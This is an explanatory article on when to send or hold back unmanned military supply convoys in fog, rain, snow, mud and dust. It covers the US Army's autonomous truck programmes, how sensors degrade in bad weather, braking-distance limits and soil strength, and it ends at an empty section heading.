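# Autonomous convoys in poor weather and rough terrain: when to send them and when to hold them back

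## What is an unmanned convoy, and what has to be decided before it leaves?

An unmanned convoy is a column of military supply vehicles, some or all of which have no driver aboard. Software drives them, a soldier drives them remotely, or each one follows the path of a vehicle in front. Engineers call such a vehicle an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). Armies want these convoys mainly because roadside bombs killed and maimed so many people on supply runs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but also because drivers need sleep.

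Suppose a transport unit has to send five trucks of ammunition up a dirt road to soldiers who are running short. It is seven in the morning, the road is wet from overnight rain, and fog is forecast until noon. With two soldiers in each cab, ten people would travel, and the officer in charge would know roughly what to ask: whether the drivers can see, whether the road will hold, and how badly the forward unit needs the load. If the cabs are empty, the officer has a reason to send the trucks sooner, because those ten lives are no longer at stake, but also a reason to wait, because nobody is there to wipe a lens or get out and check a puddle. How much each reason matters depends first on how the trucks drive.

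### Three ways to drive a truck with nobody in it

In leader-follower driving, driverless trucks repeat the path of a lead vehicle, which usually has a soldier at the wheel. Military Times (2021) compared the US Army's version to the video game Pac-Man, in that the leader drops electronic "pellets" along its path and sensors on the trucks behind pick them up. A drive-by-wire kit, which lets a computer work the accelerator, brakes and steering, then moves each follower along the same path. The followers do little besides copy the leader, and will not stop at a stop sign or turn left on their own.

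In this mode, a driver and a truck commander still ride in the lead vehicle, other soldiers guard the column, and someone has to take over when a wreck or an ambush blocks the way. For the five trucks in the fog, the mode cuts the number of people in the cabs from ten to two.

Sources differ on how many trucks can follow one leader. Military Times put the usual number at nine. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) gave four as the working number and nine as a goal for the 2030s. Four is the better figure because Johnson commanded the company that was testing the trucks. A convoy in Saudi Arabia three years later used a mode that allowed only one to three followers. *U.S. Army, Lockheed Martin demonstrate 5G Capability* (Halleaux, 2021) described a column whose lead vehicle could also be unmanned.

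In waypoint navigation, software drives the truck along a route of points set in advance. Most of the human work comes before departure, when a planner chooses the points and judges whether the map still matches the road after a night of rain. Nobody needs to be on the road during the trip. This mode places the greatest demands on the software, which has to detect a washed-out culvert or a fallen tree without a soldier ahead to read the ground.

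Teleoperation is driving from a distance over a radio, satellite or cable link. A human still judges the road, but through a camera, and fog obscures that view just as it would through a windscreen. Overland AI (2026), a company that sells self-driving software and so has an interest in the comparison, wrote that remote control limits each operator to one vehicle and makes the operation depend on communications. By that account, the five trucks would need five remote drivers and five links that hold for the whole trip. Ukrainian units, which send ground robots to the front in all seasons, know both constraints well.

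One truck can switch between modes. *Lead, follow, or let the truck follow for you* (Wakefield, 2021) reports an engineer telling officers that the Army's test vehicles could drive independently, be controlled remotely or follow a leader. A commander can therefore put a soldier in front for the bad stretches and do without one on the good stretches, provided that the trucks can do the same things in fog and mud as on a dry range.

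### What the US Army has built, and what it has shown

Most of the evidence on that point comes from one long American effort, though other armies, including Germany's, have run their own trials. The US Army has worked on self-driving vehicles since 1999, and in 2017 it started a demonstration called Expedient Leader Follower. It used the Palletized Load System, a ten-wheeled truck from the early 1990s that carries containers and pallets. Oshkosh Defense supplied the drive-by-wire kit, and Robotic Research, a Maryland firm later renamed Forterra, supplied the autonomy software. The 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, got 60 of these trucks, its entire fleet, and in September 2020 began a year of ordinary training with them. Engineers revised the software about every 90 days, and when soldiers asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras, the engineers added them in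 the next revision.

The boldest statement about weather dates from this period, when Johnson and colleagues wrote that one truck could lead four others "day and night, in all drivable weather conditions, and over all drivable surfaces". They included the company commander and the official who led development of the requirement, so they knew the trucks well but also had a stake in them. Their article reports no results for rain, fog, snow or mud, and it doesn't explain who decides whether weather is drivable. If "drivable" means that the soldier in the lead truck can still drive, then human eyesight sets the limit. The claim would then depend on whether the followers' sensors still work whenever that soldier can see well enough to drive, which the article doesn't address.

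The mileage reported at the time does not settle the question. Military Times counted at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles at Fort Polk, with soldiers riding along. If those are truck miles, they come to about 33 for each of the 60 trucks. Tadjdeh (2022), in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, reported more than 3,000 further miles of robotic driving at a single exercise, but that was in the desert at Yuma, Arizona, a poor place to test driving in fog. A Robotic Research executive told Tadjdeh that the basic software needed little more work before deployment, but listed tougher sensors among the work that remained.

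Major General Glenn Dean, who then ran the Army office responsible for ground combat vehicles, was less optimistic. After an assessment of off-road software, he said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*. Even those tests had used trails and unimproved roads, not open country. His remark does not flatly contradict the 2021 claim, because he was speaking of vehicles that drive themselves, and a follower has a much easier job than a truck that must find its own way. But it is a good reason not to assume that a claim about followers also holds for waypoint navigation.

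Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* reported that in 2023 the Army wound down the demonstration and paid to turn the robotic trucks back into ordinary ones. The Army presented this as a change in how it would buy the technology. Instead of developing its own, it would hold a competition among companies, called the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), for kits that could handle convoys, waypoint navigation and teleoperation. That December it signed agreements worth $14.8 million with Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics for four prototypes each, with options that would bring the total to 41 (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*).

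Meanwhile, in July 2023, three trucks covered a short off-road course in Kuwait with no soldier steering the trailing vehicles. Moore (2023) called the climate incredibly difficult in *1st TSC demonstrates autonomous vehicles in Kuwait*. In May 2024, soldiers ran a convoy on Saudi highways. In *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024* (Black, 2024), a lieutenant who commanded the convoy said the system enhances the Army's truck drivers and does not replace them. Both outings are evidence about heat and long hours, but not about wet dirt roads in fog.

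The schedule has changed several times. In slides from February 2024, the Army's project manager, Kyle Bruner, aimed to field the system in fiscal 2026, with one soldier leading four unmanned trucks, as a step toward eventual full autonomy. A year later the Army had narrowed the field to Carnegie and Forterra and hoped for 2027, if budgets allowed. The general in charge of sustainment expected truck companies to move 50 percent more, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. Early in 2026 the target for the first prototypes was the start of fiscal 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* later reported that the Army had chosen Carnegie sooner than planned and moved the date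 up to the middle of fiscal 2027, or about spring 2027.

On June 3, 2026, the Army asked Carnegie alone for a proposal, due in nine days, to produce the system under a ten-year contract. The notice, in SamSearch's *AUTONOMOUS TRANSPORT VEHICLE SYSTEM (ATV-S)* (2026), describes all three driving modes but does not mention weather. As of early December, the Army does not appear to have announced an award. Carnegie's prototype agreement is expected to run out on December 11, 2026, according to Federal Compass' *GROUND EXPEDITIONARY AUTONOMY RETROFIT SYSTEMS (GEARS) PROGRAM*.

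So the trucks that will reach a unit in 2027 carry a different company's kit from the trucks in the 2021 claim. The Army has also abandoned the Robotic Technology Kernel, the software library that its engineers had merged into the older trucks, as its chief technology officer confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. The new trucks will have to show again whatever the Fort Polk trucks could do in the rain.

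The same question will apply to more vehicles now on the way. In August 2026 the Army picked five firms for Project SUSTAINMENT, which will use medium-sized robots to deliver supplies close to the front. Field tests are planned to start in 2027 (Molinelli, *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, 2026). In November Neya won a $5.9 million contract to link unmanned boats and ground vehicles into one fuel delivery system (Seapower, *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract*, 2026).

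### Four decisions, not one

A phrase like "all drivable weather" is a problem partly because it lumps together several decisions that different people make at different times.

Months before any run, the responsible authority has to decide in what weather and light, on what roads and at what speeds the system may drive itself. Engineers call these operating limits the operational design domain. For illustration, a limit might read "unpaved roads, daylight, visibility above 200 metres, no more than 30 kilometres an hour". The limits depend on tests, and tests apply to a particular version of the software. The Army's test command was due to run safety tests on version 2.0 of the older trucks' software while engineers were changing the code every 90 days, so keeping an approval up to date takes work of its own. It can also be tempting to set limits so broad that they don't help an officer decide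 whether to send out five trucks when fog is forecast. In a press release about a different Army project, Forterra (2025) described the aim as a system that works across "all Operational Design Domains".

That officer makes the dispatch decision, which is whether to send the convoy now, send it under restrictions, delay it or cancel the run. Operating limits are only one factor in this decision. Even if the trucks are approved for the forecast fog, it may be right to wait until noon if the forward unit can last the day, or to send two trucks now and three later. If they aren't approved, the officer can still put drivers in the cabs or ask somebody more senior to accept the risk. The officer also has to weigh need, the enemy and the state of the road, none of which is covered by an approval signed months ago.

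How the convoy drives is a separate choice. Higgins writes that the Army wanted ATV-S to give commanders flexibility in choosing modes, and HigherGov's *Robotics and Applique Systems*, a summary of the Army's 2026 budget request, describes convoy commanders adjusting the level of automation to suit the mission. On the Saudi highways, the officer leading the column gave the robotic commands. Lamps on each truck showed blue for a human driver, steady amber for a robot awaiting a command, and flashing amber for a robot carrying one out. In the fog case, this choice could matter more than the hour of departure. A run that would be reckless by waypoint navigation may be reasonable behind a soldier who knows the road, though it would put two people back on that road.

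The last decision, whether to continue, stop or turn back, comes up repeatedly after the trucks have left. Fog may thicken, or the road may turn out to be softer further on, so that a convoy that set out within its limits is now outside them. Often the software has to react before any human can. When a vehicle can no longer continue within its limits, the software should bring it to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Robotic Research worked on something close to this under the name "safe harbor", a set of functions that control what a truck does after an attack or a sensor breakdown. In a war, however, a truck that stops at the roadside may be safe for traffic but in plain view of the enemy. Turning back is also difficult, because loaded trucks with trailers cannot easily turn round on a narrow road. The Army's engineers had to build a feature that lets a driverless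 column reverse with trailers without a soldier getting out to lock a pin.

### How a run fails

A run can fail because of blocked sensors, vehicles getting stuck, overturning or colliding, a lost link, or enemy attack. Weather and terrain contribute to most of these failures.

Mud on a lens or fog leaves the software with too little information to drive. Ideally, the truck detects this and stops. A truck bogs down when its wheels sink until they spin and it cannot pull itself out. It is most likely to overturn with a tall load on a side slope or soft road edge. Collisions happen when the software fails to detect an obstacle or a person, or when a following truck cannot brake in time on a slick surface to avoid the truck ahead.

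Losing the link affects each mode differently. A teleoperated truck no longer has a driver. Followers depend on a wireless connection to the leader, so they may have to stop as well. A truck following waypoints can keep going, possibly without anyone knowing where it is. Enemy attack is a danger in every mode, but in leader-follower driving the only people on board are in the lead truck, and the convoy can't move without a leader. The Robotic Research executive said any truck in the company's convoys could take over as leader.

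One of these failures can also lead to another. A dirty sensor triggers a safe stop, the stopped truck blocks a one-lane road, and the four trucks behind it become stationary targets. The convoy then needs recovery, which means retrieving vehicles that are stuck, overturned or disabled. Recovering a loaded ten-wheeled truck from mud generally takes a heavy recovery vehicle and a crew, who must drive up the same road in the same fog. An officer who sends out five unmanned trucks may therefore have to send soldiers after them two hours later.

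## What do rain, fog, snow and dust do to a vehicle's sensors?

Most self-driving trucks combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Some add a thermal camera, which forms an image from heat. The driving software can only react to what these sensors pick up, so bad weather can make a truck miss an obstacle, brake for one that isn't there, or lose its position on the map. Each sensor is prone to a different mix of these errors, so a forecast of "poor visibility" has different implications for a camera than for a radar.

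### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from an object never reaches the camera, while daylight bounces off the droplets into the lens. The object grows fainter and a bright veil builds up in front of it. The usual formula for one pixel is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the light the object would send in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance. The extinction coefficient β is the rate, per metre, at which fog removes light. As t approaches zero, only A remains and the object disappears.

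Meteorologists use the same law to define visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, extinction is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, uses extinction values of 0.018 per metre for a visibility of 165 m, 0.03 for 100 m and 0.06 for 50 m. In the 50 m fog, an object 30 m away keeps about 17% of its contrast. A white van would probably still stand out, but a brown rock on a brown road has little contrast even in clear air.

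On real roads, a camera held up far better in fog than the lidar on the same car. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, over two weeks in February and two in December, and made further recordings in a fog chamber. They trained software to find cars using only clear-weather data, then tested it in bad weather. They measured its performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cars and false alarms. On the cars that were easiest to detect, the camera alone scored 85 in clear weather and 88 in fog with visibility below 100 m. Fog does not improve a camera, but Bijelic and colleagues note that scores can rise in bad weather because the scenes are simpler, with fewer cars hiding one another.

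Water on the lens can be worse than water in the air. It blurs and defocuses the image, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), and it is also common. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the 58 recordings in K-Radar, a driving dataset that deliberately includes bad weather, by how much of the camera image was usable. Snow, rain or fog hid the whole image in nine recordings and part of it in 28. Dirt roads add mud, which most affects a remote driver, who may have only the camera image.

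### Lidar

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, out and back, so it loses more than the light entering a camera. Compared with the same return in clear air, the strength that remains is

P(fog) / P(clear) = e^(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α is the extinction coefficient again. At 50 m visibility, α is about 0.06 per metre. For an object 30 m away, the exponent is 2 × 0.06 × 30 = 3.6, and e^(−3.6) is about 0.027. The return has about 3% of its clear-air strength. At 15 m it would have 17%, and at 50 m only a quarter of one percent.

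Whether 3% is enough depends on the laser and the object. *LIBRE* (2020) compared many lidars on a 200 m indoor track, in fog with visibilities between 10 and 80 m. Some returns from white road markers and high-grade reflectors still came through, but they were weaker. Bijelic and colleagues found that the lidar's reach fell to about 25 m when visibility dropped below 50 m. On their road recordings, lidar alone scored 73 on easy-to-detect cars in clear weather and 29 in dense fog. Standard software for combining camera and lidar data also became less accurate, and some versions did worse than the camera alone because their training had made them rely on the two sensors agreeing.

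A newer experiment shows how hard it is to turn fog density into a detection distance. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) drove a car with two roof lidars toward a parked car on a closed track in heavy fog. The software first detected the parked car at 27 to 47 m, depending on the run. Lee used echoes from the fog, which other systems throw away, to estimate how far the lidar can reach at each moment. On two long recordings, Lee estimated an extinction of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre and converted it into a range of 17 to 19 m.

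That range is uncertain. Lee divides 3.912 by the extinction and attributes the constant to the 5% contrast threshold, but 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50, which corresponds to 2%. The constant for 5% is 3.0, which would give a range of about 14 m. The extinction estimate alone also barely predicted when the car would be detected. Lee needed a statistical model with four inputs to reduce the average error to 2 m, over six fog scenarios on one track. The detector's mistakes may matter more to a convoy. In heavy fog it sometimes missed the parked car and sometimes reported a car in a clump of fog. Its confidence scores looked normal in both cases, so a truck with such a detector would get no warning that it should slow down.

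Those false cars arise because droplets and flakes near the sensor reflect laser light too. In snow and rain the false points are scattered, and Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, put their maximum range at roughly 10 to 20 m. In fog and dust they cluster at the edge of the cloud and form a "wall", as *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson, 2025) describes it. During a tunnel test in *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024), the software treated dust as an obstacle that stayed a constant distance ahead. The software kept trying to steer round the dust, although the way was clear. The laser may get through thin dust and detect what lies behind, but dense dust may block it, and *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) lists complete loss of lidar data among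 the possible outcomes.

Sources disagree about how much rain affects sensors. *Adaptive Sensor Fusion for Robust Perception in Dense Fog* cites controlled experiments in which heavy rain cut lidar range by up to half, and *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts the chance of detecting distant objects in heavy rain below 50%, but Gupta and colleagues cite work that found no substantial effect even from heavy rainfall. Artificial rain may explain part of the disagreement. In the *LIBRE* tests, most lidars registered the sprinkler water as vertical pillars, which natural rain does not form, and Gupta and colleagues mention a test in which dense mist near the nozzles behaved like fog. I would trust road data over sprinkler data, but there is much less road data.

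No lidar wavelength is best in all weather. Most lidars use 905 nanometres (nm) and some use 1,550. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) reports that the longer wavelength appears to reach farther in heavy fog, because eye-safety rules allow a stronger beam. But *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes a drive through heavy rain in which the 1,550 nm lidar returned far fewer and weaker points, because water absorbs that light. The 905 nm lidar kept more of its points but added scattered false ones from drops and splashes.

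Many vehicles also use lidar to find their position, by matching each scan to a stored map. Falling snow does little harm to this method. Gupta and colleagues tested it on *Boreas* (2022), a dataset of more than 350 km recorded on one repeated route over a year. With a map made in sunshine, the typical position error in heavy snowfall was 12 cm, slightly better than in sun or rain, partly because the car drove more slowly. In simulated dense fog, the method failed on the raw scans. After the researchers filtered out the fog points, the typical error was 18 cm and the worst was 2 m. Every method they tried for building a new map while driving failed in dense fog, so a truck would be more likely to lose its position on an unmapped road than on a mapped one.

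Snow on the ground changes the shape of the landscape. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) located a car in suburban streets using a map made on a clear day. When ploughed snow lay along the roadside, the average height error rose from 3 cm to 19 cm. The error along the road hardly changed, so the car would still have steered correctly. A map made with the snowbanks in place reduced the height error to about 6 cm.

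### Radar

*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that fog and dust have little or no effect on automotive radar. The radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and its waves largely pass by particles much smaller than that. The artificial fog droplets in the *LIBRE* chamber, for example, measured 7.5 thousandths of a millimetre, some 500 times smaller than the wavelength. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the returns and shortens the range. It can also produce false echoes close to the vehicle. Snow generally does less harm than rain, depending on how wet it is.

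A film of water on a radar's cover can bend the beam, but a layer of ice has no measurable effect. A camera, by contrast, is useless when its lens is frozen over.

Radar's weakness is its lack of detail. The radar that Bijelic and colleagues used could separate objects only if they were at least a degree apart, or about half a metre at 30 m, so a person standing beside a parked truck could merge with it. Used alone, the radar scored 10 on easy cars in clear weather and 16 in dense fog, so fog did not lower a score that was already poor. It could report at most 100 targets at a time, and newer models do better. Many older automotive radars also cannot measure height, which makes it hard to tell an overhanging branch from a tree across the road.

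Radar can keep track of a vehicle's position in weather that makes lidar fail, but it needs landmarks. On a farm route with dirt and gravel sections, Lisus and colleagues mapped the road on one run and tried to locate the car on nine others. They counted a run as a success if the errors along and across the road stayed below 3 m. Lidar succeeded on all nine runs and radar on five. In half of the farm recordings they followed another car to raise dust, but that amount of dust evidently did not make lidar fail. In dense forest, radar succeeded on all three runs and lidar on only one. The 3 m criterion is generous for a military convoy, since an error of that size on a one-lane track would put the truck in the ditch.

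### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that objects give off, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre, so it needs no light. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) cites night-time tests in which a thermal camera detected pedestrians at 165 m, compared with 59 m for a camera with its own near-infrared lamp.

The value of thermal cameras in fog is less certain. The same survey describes them as unaffected by fog, and *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) calculates that even very dense fog barely reduces the radiation that gets through. But *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) shows a scene in deep winter fog where water absorbed enough infrared to visibly lower the contrast. Fogs differ in droplet size and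 depth, which may explain the disagreement. It seems safer to plan for the loss of contrast shown in the 2024 paper. Cold, damp air can also chill the camera's housing enough to affect the detector.

A thermal camera fails most often when an object and its background have the same temperature. This effect, called thermal crossover, tends to occur shortly after sunrise and around sunset. At those times, a soldier or a warm engine would stand out on a wet road, but a fallen branch or a rock might not. Thermal cameras are therefore good at detecting people and vehicles but poor at detecting hazards on the road itself. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) adds that these cameras have trouble identifying what kind of object they have detected at long distance.

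### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy is to delete the false points from the lidar data. Snow filters look for points with few neighbours or weak returns, but thin and distant objects produce such points too. Yan and Bengtsson compared five filters on one winter road recording with about 171,000 labelled points. The most aggressive filter removed 97% of the snow, but 53% of the points it deleted were real objects. Their own filter removed 93% of the snow, and 9% of the points it deleted were real objects. An older filter completely erased the signal towers in a separate test at a Swedish railway crossing, with simulated rain of 50 mm an hour. Such a filter might also erase poles and thin branches beside an off-road track.

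The filter that did badly there scored above 90% on both measures when Gupta and colleagues tried it on snow recordings from the same dataset. This is probably because they adapted its settings to the lidar, whereas Yan and Bengtsson used the published settings because adjusting them was laborious. An army that bought such a filter would therefore have to retune it for each sensor and each kind of weather.

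Filtering also shortens the lidar's range, because distant points are sparse and resemble noise. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, simple filters cut the range by 60 to 70% in snow and by 80% in dense fog. Filters that adjust to distance cut it by only about 3% in snow but still by 60% in fog. They improved vehicle detection only within about 10 m. The snow detection test used 32-line lidar scans from the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, which Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020) recorded around Waterloo, Ontario. The dataset contains 7,000 winter frames from eight cameras and a lidar, but no radar, so it cannot show whether radar would have detected what the lidar missed.

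A simple change of lidar setting helps against dust. One laser pulse can produce several echoes, and a lidar can report the strongest or the farthest. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, tested both settings on equipment for a self-driving dump truck. The strongest echo often came from the dust, while the farthest came from the ground and objects behind it. They then filtered out weak echoes above ground level, and the traffic cones and a mannequin remained in the scans. The method suits a supply truck well, though the paper gives only example scans, not detection rates. A dark, wet object might return as little light as dust, and the filter would then remove it too.

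Some researchers record the entire returning signal instead of one or two echoes, to look for an object's faint peak behind the fog's strong one. *Fog-FWL* (2026) is a dataset for this purpose, made with a fog machine between the lidar and parked vehicles. It grades a recording as hard when less than 40% of the clear-air echo remains, because parts of the vehicles then start to disappear. Under the attenuation law, in fog with 50 m visibility, the echo would fall below 40% for objects more than about 8 m from the sensor.

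Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. It keeps radar's resistance to weather and adds detail. However, *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that its points are sparse, its field of view is limited and it performs worse than lidar and cameras. The paper proposes mounting two of these radars, which adds hardware to every truck.

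Most developers prefer sensor fusion, which combines several sensors so that one can compensate for another. It works well when the software can identify unreliable sensors. In the dense-fog test by Bijelic and colleagues, a fusion system that weighted each sensor by how much information its signal contained scored 81 on cars of medium difficulty, compared with 78 for the camera alone and 25 for lidar alone. Without such weighting, an extra sensor can make results worse. When Park and colleagues added a camera to a lidar-and-radar system and weather had covered the whole lens, the score fell from 59 to 56. In a second system, it fell from 39 to as low as 25. They then trained the software to estimate which parts of the image were reliable, which restored both scores almost exactly.

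Even so, their best system scored only 60 in heavy snow, against 82 in normal weather. It scored 94 in fog, which is another sign that the scenes in these datasets differ in more than the weather. The camera branch doubled the computation and slowed the system from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second. At 43 km/h, a truck would travel nearly 3 m between frames.

No software can restore an image that mud has blocked, so vehicles need to be able to detect dirt and remove it. Detection means estimating how much of the lens is covered and where, and *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that even human labellers disagree about the degree. For removal, *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) proposes blowing air across the lens. Among the alternatives it surveys, water-repellent sprays wear off, and an ultrasonic cleaner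 that shakes drops loose costs over 100 euros, serves one camera and needs its own power supply and electronics. Neither alternative seems designed for caked mud, which generally takes a wiper and a limited supply of washer fluid.

Heating keeps ice and condensation off a sensor but uses electrical power. It could also briefly degrade a radar's performance by melting harmless ice into a film of water. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* recommends that the vehicle continuously monitor the state of its cleaning system and include this in its risk estimate. An officer would want the same information before departure, since a truck with an empty washer tank has a shorter useful range in mud.

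### Which results carry over to dirt roads

Fog weakens a laser pulse over a field just as it does over a motorway, so the attenuation law holds anywhere. The detection scores do not necessarily apply off-road. Bijelic and colleagues measured how well cars were detected on ordinary roads, and Park and colleagues did the same for sedans. The driving in *Boreas* and the Canadian dataset was also on public roads, and Lee's target was a car on a test track. A car is large, has a familiar shape and carries reflectors. A convoy on a wet dirt road has to find rocks, stumps and washouts, and none of these experiments gives a detection rate for them.

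Rough ground also degrades the sensors directly. According to Otsuki and colleagues, strong vibration disturbs the motion sensors and distorts lidar scans, and mud gets on the sensor surfaces. They add that most public off-road datasets come from small robots or passenger-sized vehicles, whose sensors sit lower than those of a large truck. The dirt and gravel recordings by Lisus and colleagues are the closest match to a supply route, but they test whether a car can find its position, not whether it can detect an obstacle. A detection distance measured on pavement is best treated as an upper limit for an unpaved track.

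### From sight to speed

A truck that can detect an obstacle at a certain distance must be able to stop within it. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes act, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. Suppose the trucks can reliably detect a rock at 30 m and need half a second to react. With a friction of 0.3, typical of packed snow or slick mud, the highest safe speed is about 43 km/h. On ice, with a friction of 0.1, it is 26 km/h.

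| Reliable detection | Friction 0.1 (ice) | Friction 0.3 (packed snow, slick mud) | Friction 0.7 (dry pavement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 18 km/h | 29 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 30 m | 26 km/h | 43 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 60 m | 37 km/h | 63 km/h | 92 km/h |

Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, halving the detection distance cuts the safe speed by only about a third. As fog thickens, a convoy therefore has to slow down long before it has to stop. A 20 km trip would take 19 minutes at 62 km/h and 46 minutes at 26 km/h, and a commander may well accept the longer time.

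Half a second is an optimistic delay, because software that runs at 4.2 frames a second and waits for two frames to confirm an obstacle takes nearly that long before the brakes begin to move. With a remote driver, the video delay and human reaction time could easily bring the total to 1.5 seconds, which lowers the speed limit at 30 m and a friction of 0.3 from 43 to about 35 km/h. The formula also assumes level ground. On a ten percent downhill slope with a friction of 0.1, gravity cancels the braking force, so the truck cannot stop at any speed.

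Lee suggests using the estimated lidar range to cap a vehicle's speed in this way, which is sound as long as the estimate is the distance at which the lidar detects obstacles reliably, not the farthest distance at which it ever detects one. But the cap also depends on friction, which cameras, lidar and radar do not measure directly. If the software assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3 and drives at 43 km/h, but the road is icy, the truck will need 78 m to stop for a rock it detected 30 m away.

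## When will the ground carry the vehicles?

Slippery surfaces lengthen stopping distances, but wet soil may also keep a truck from picking up speed in the first place. The ground has to support the truck's weight and resist the backward push of its wheels, which otherwise spin. A clay road that does both when dry can fail at either after a night of rain. The officer with five loaded trucks and a wet dirt road therefore needs an estimate of soil strength as well as a fog forecast.

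### How soil fails under a wheel

A tyre sinks until the soil beneath it is dense enough to bear the load. Engineers often describe this with a power law,

p = k·zⁿ

where p is the pressure under the tyre, z is the depth it sinks, and k and n are constants that they find by pressing plates into the same soil. The deeper the wheel sinks, the more soil it has to compress and push ahead of it. NATO (2021), in a standard for software that predicts off-road movement, describes this compacting and bulldozing as normally the largest resistance an off-road vehicle faces.

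To overcome that resistance, the wheel pushes backward against the soil, which can take only so much before it shears. The limit is

τ = c + (σ − u)·tan φ

Here c is the soil's cohesion, σ is the pressure from above, u is the pressure of water in the pores and φ is the friction angle, which reflects how well the grains resist sliding past one another. In damp soil, u is negative, and this suction pulls the grains together. Rain removes the suction and can make u positive, so the grains bear less of the load and slide more easily.

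Slip is the share of a wheel's turning that does not move the truck forward, or 1 − v/(rω), where v is the truck's speed, r the wheel's radius and ω its rate of rotation. At 20% slip, the truck moves 8 m while 10 m of tread goes round, and at 100% it is stuck. Some slip is normal, because soil has to deform a little before it pushes back with full strength. Past that point, the tread starts to dig, which deepens the rut and increases resistance. If a driver or a computer responds with more power, the wheel digs deeper.

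### Measuring strength with a cone

US Army engineers have studied whether ground can carry vehicles since 1945, and their basic tool is still a rod with a metal cone on the end. The cone has a 30-degree point and a base of half a square inch. A soldier pushes it into the ground, and the force divided by the base area is the cone index, in pounds per square inch, though engineers usually leave out the unit. An index of 45 means that the cone goes in under about 22 pounds of force, which a soldier can apply with one hand.

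That reading can be too optimistic, because many wet clays and silts weaken when wheels knead them. The correction is a remoulding test, which *Soil Strength* describes. An engineer puts an undisturbed sample in a cylinder, takes cone readings at one-inch intervals, hits the sample 100 times with a 2.5-pound hammer falling 12 inches, and takes the readings again. The average after the blows divided by the average before them is the remoulding index. If the average drops from 60 to 51, the remoulding index is 0.85. The rating cone index is the product of the two:

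rating cone index = cone index × remoulding index

Ground with a cone index of 53 and a remoulding index of 0.85 therefore has a rating of 45.

The matching figure for the vehicle is its vehicle cone index, the lowest soil strength on which it can make a given number of passes, usually one or fifty, according to ISTVS's *ERDC Soft Soil and Cold Regions Mobility Research* (2024). According to Defense Media Network, engineers find the one-pass value by driving the vehicle on soft soil until it can no longer move. An Army training text gives a 105-millimetre howitzer an index of 21 for one pass and 49 for fifty. The layer of soil that matters can also depend on the number of passes. For a 46,000-pound tracked howitzer, it is the top six inches for one pass and the next six inches for fifty.

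Suppose each of the five trucks needs a rating of 30 for one pass and 68 for fifty, and the road is rated 45. One truck can get through, but a column of fifty cannot. Five trucks fall somewhere in between, and the two tested values do not settle where. If early passes do most of the damage, so that the required strength rises with the logarithm of the number of passes n, a rough estimate is

required rating = 30 + (68 − 30) × ln n / ln 50

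This gives about 43 for four trucks, 46 for five and 52 for ten. By this estimate, four trucks would arrive and the fifth would be in doubt. If all five returned by the same road, the total would be ten passes, although empty trucks do less damage. The formula is too rough to trust to within two points, but it shows why a commander who asks only whether one truck can use the road may get a misleading yes.

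For the same reason, a successful first run is weak evidence. If the lead truck arrives, the road is rated at least 30, but the rating could be 45 or 70. Leader-follower driving makes the problem worse because every truck drives in the same ruts. Soldiers driving the trucks often steer to one side of a deep rut. Software could do the same with a planned sideways offset if the road is wide enough and its edges are no softer than its middle.

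### From cone readings to maps

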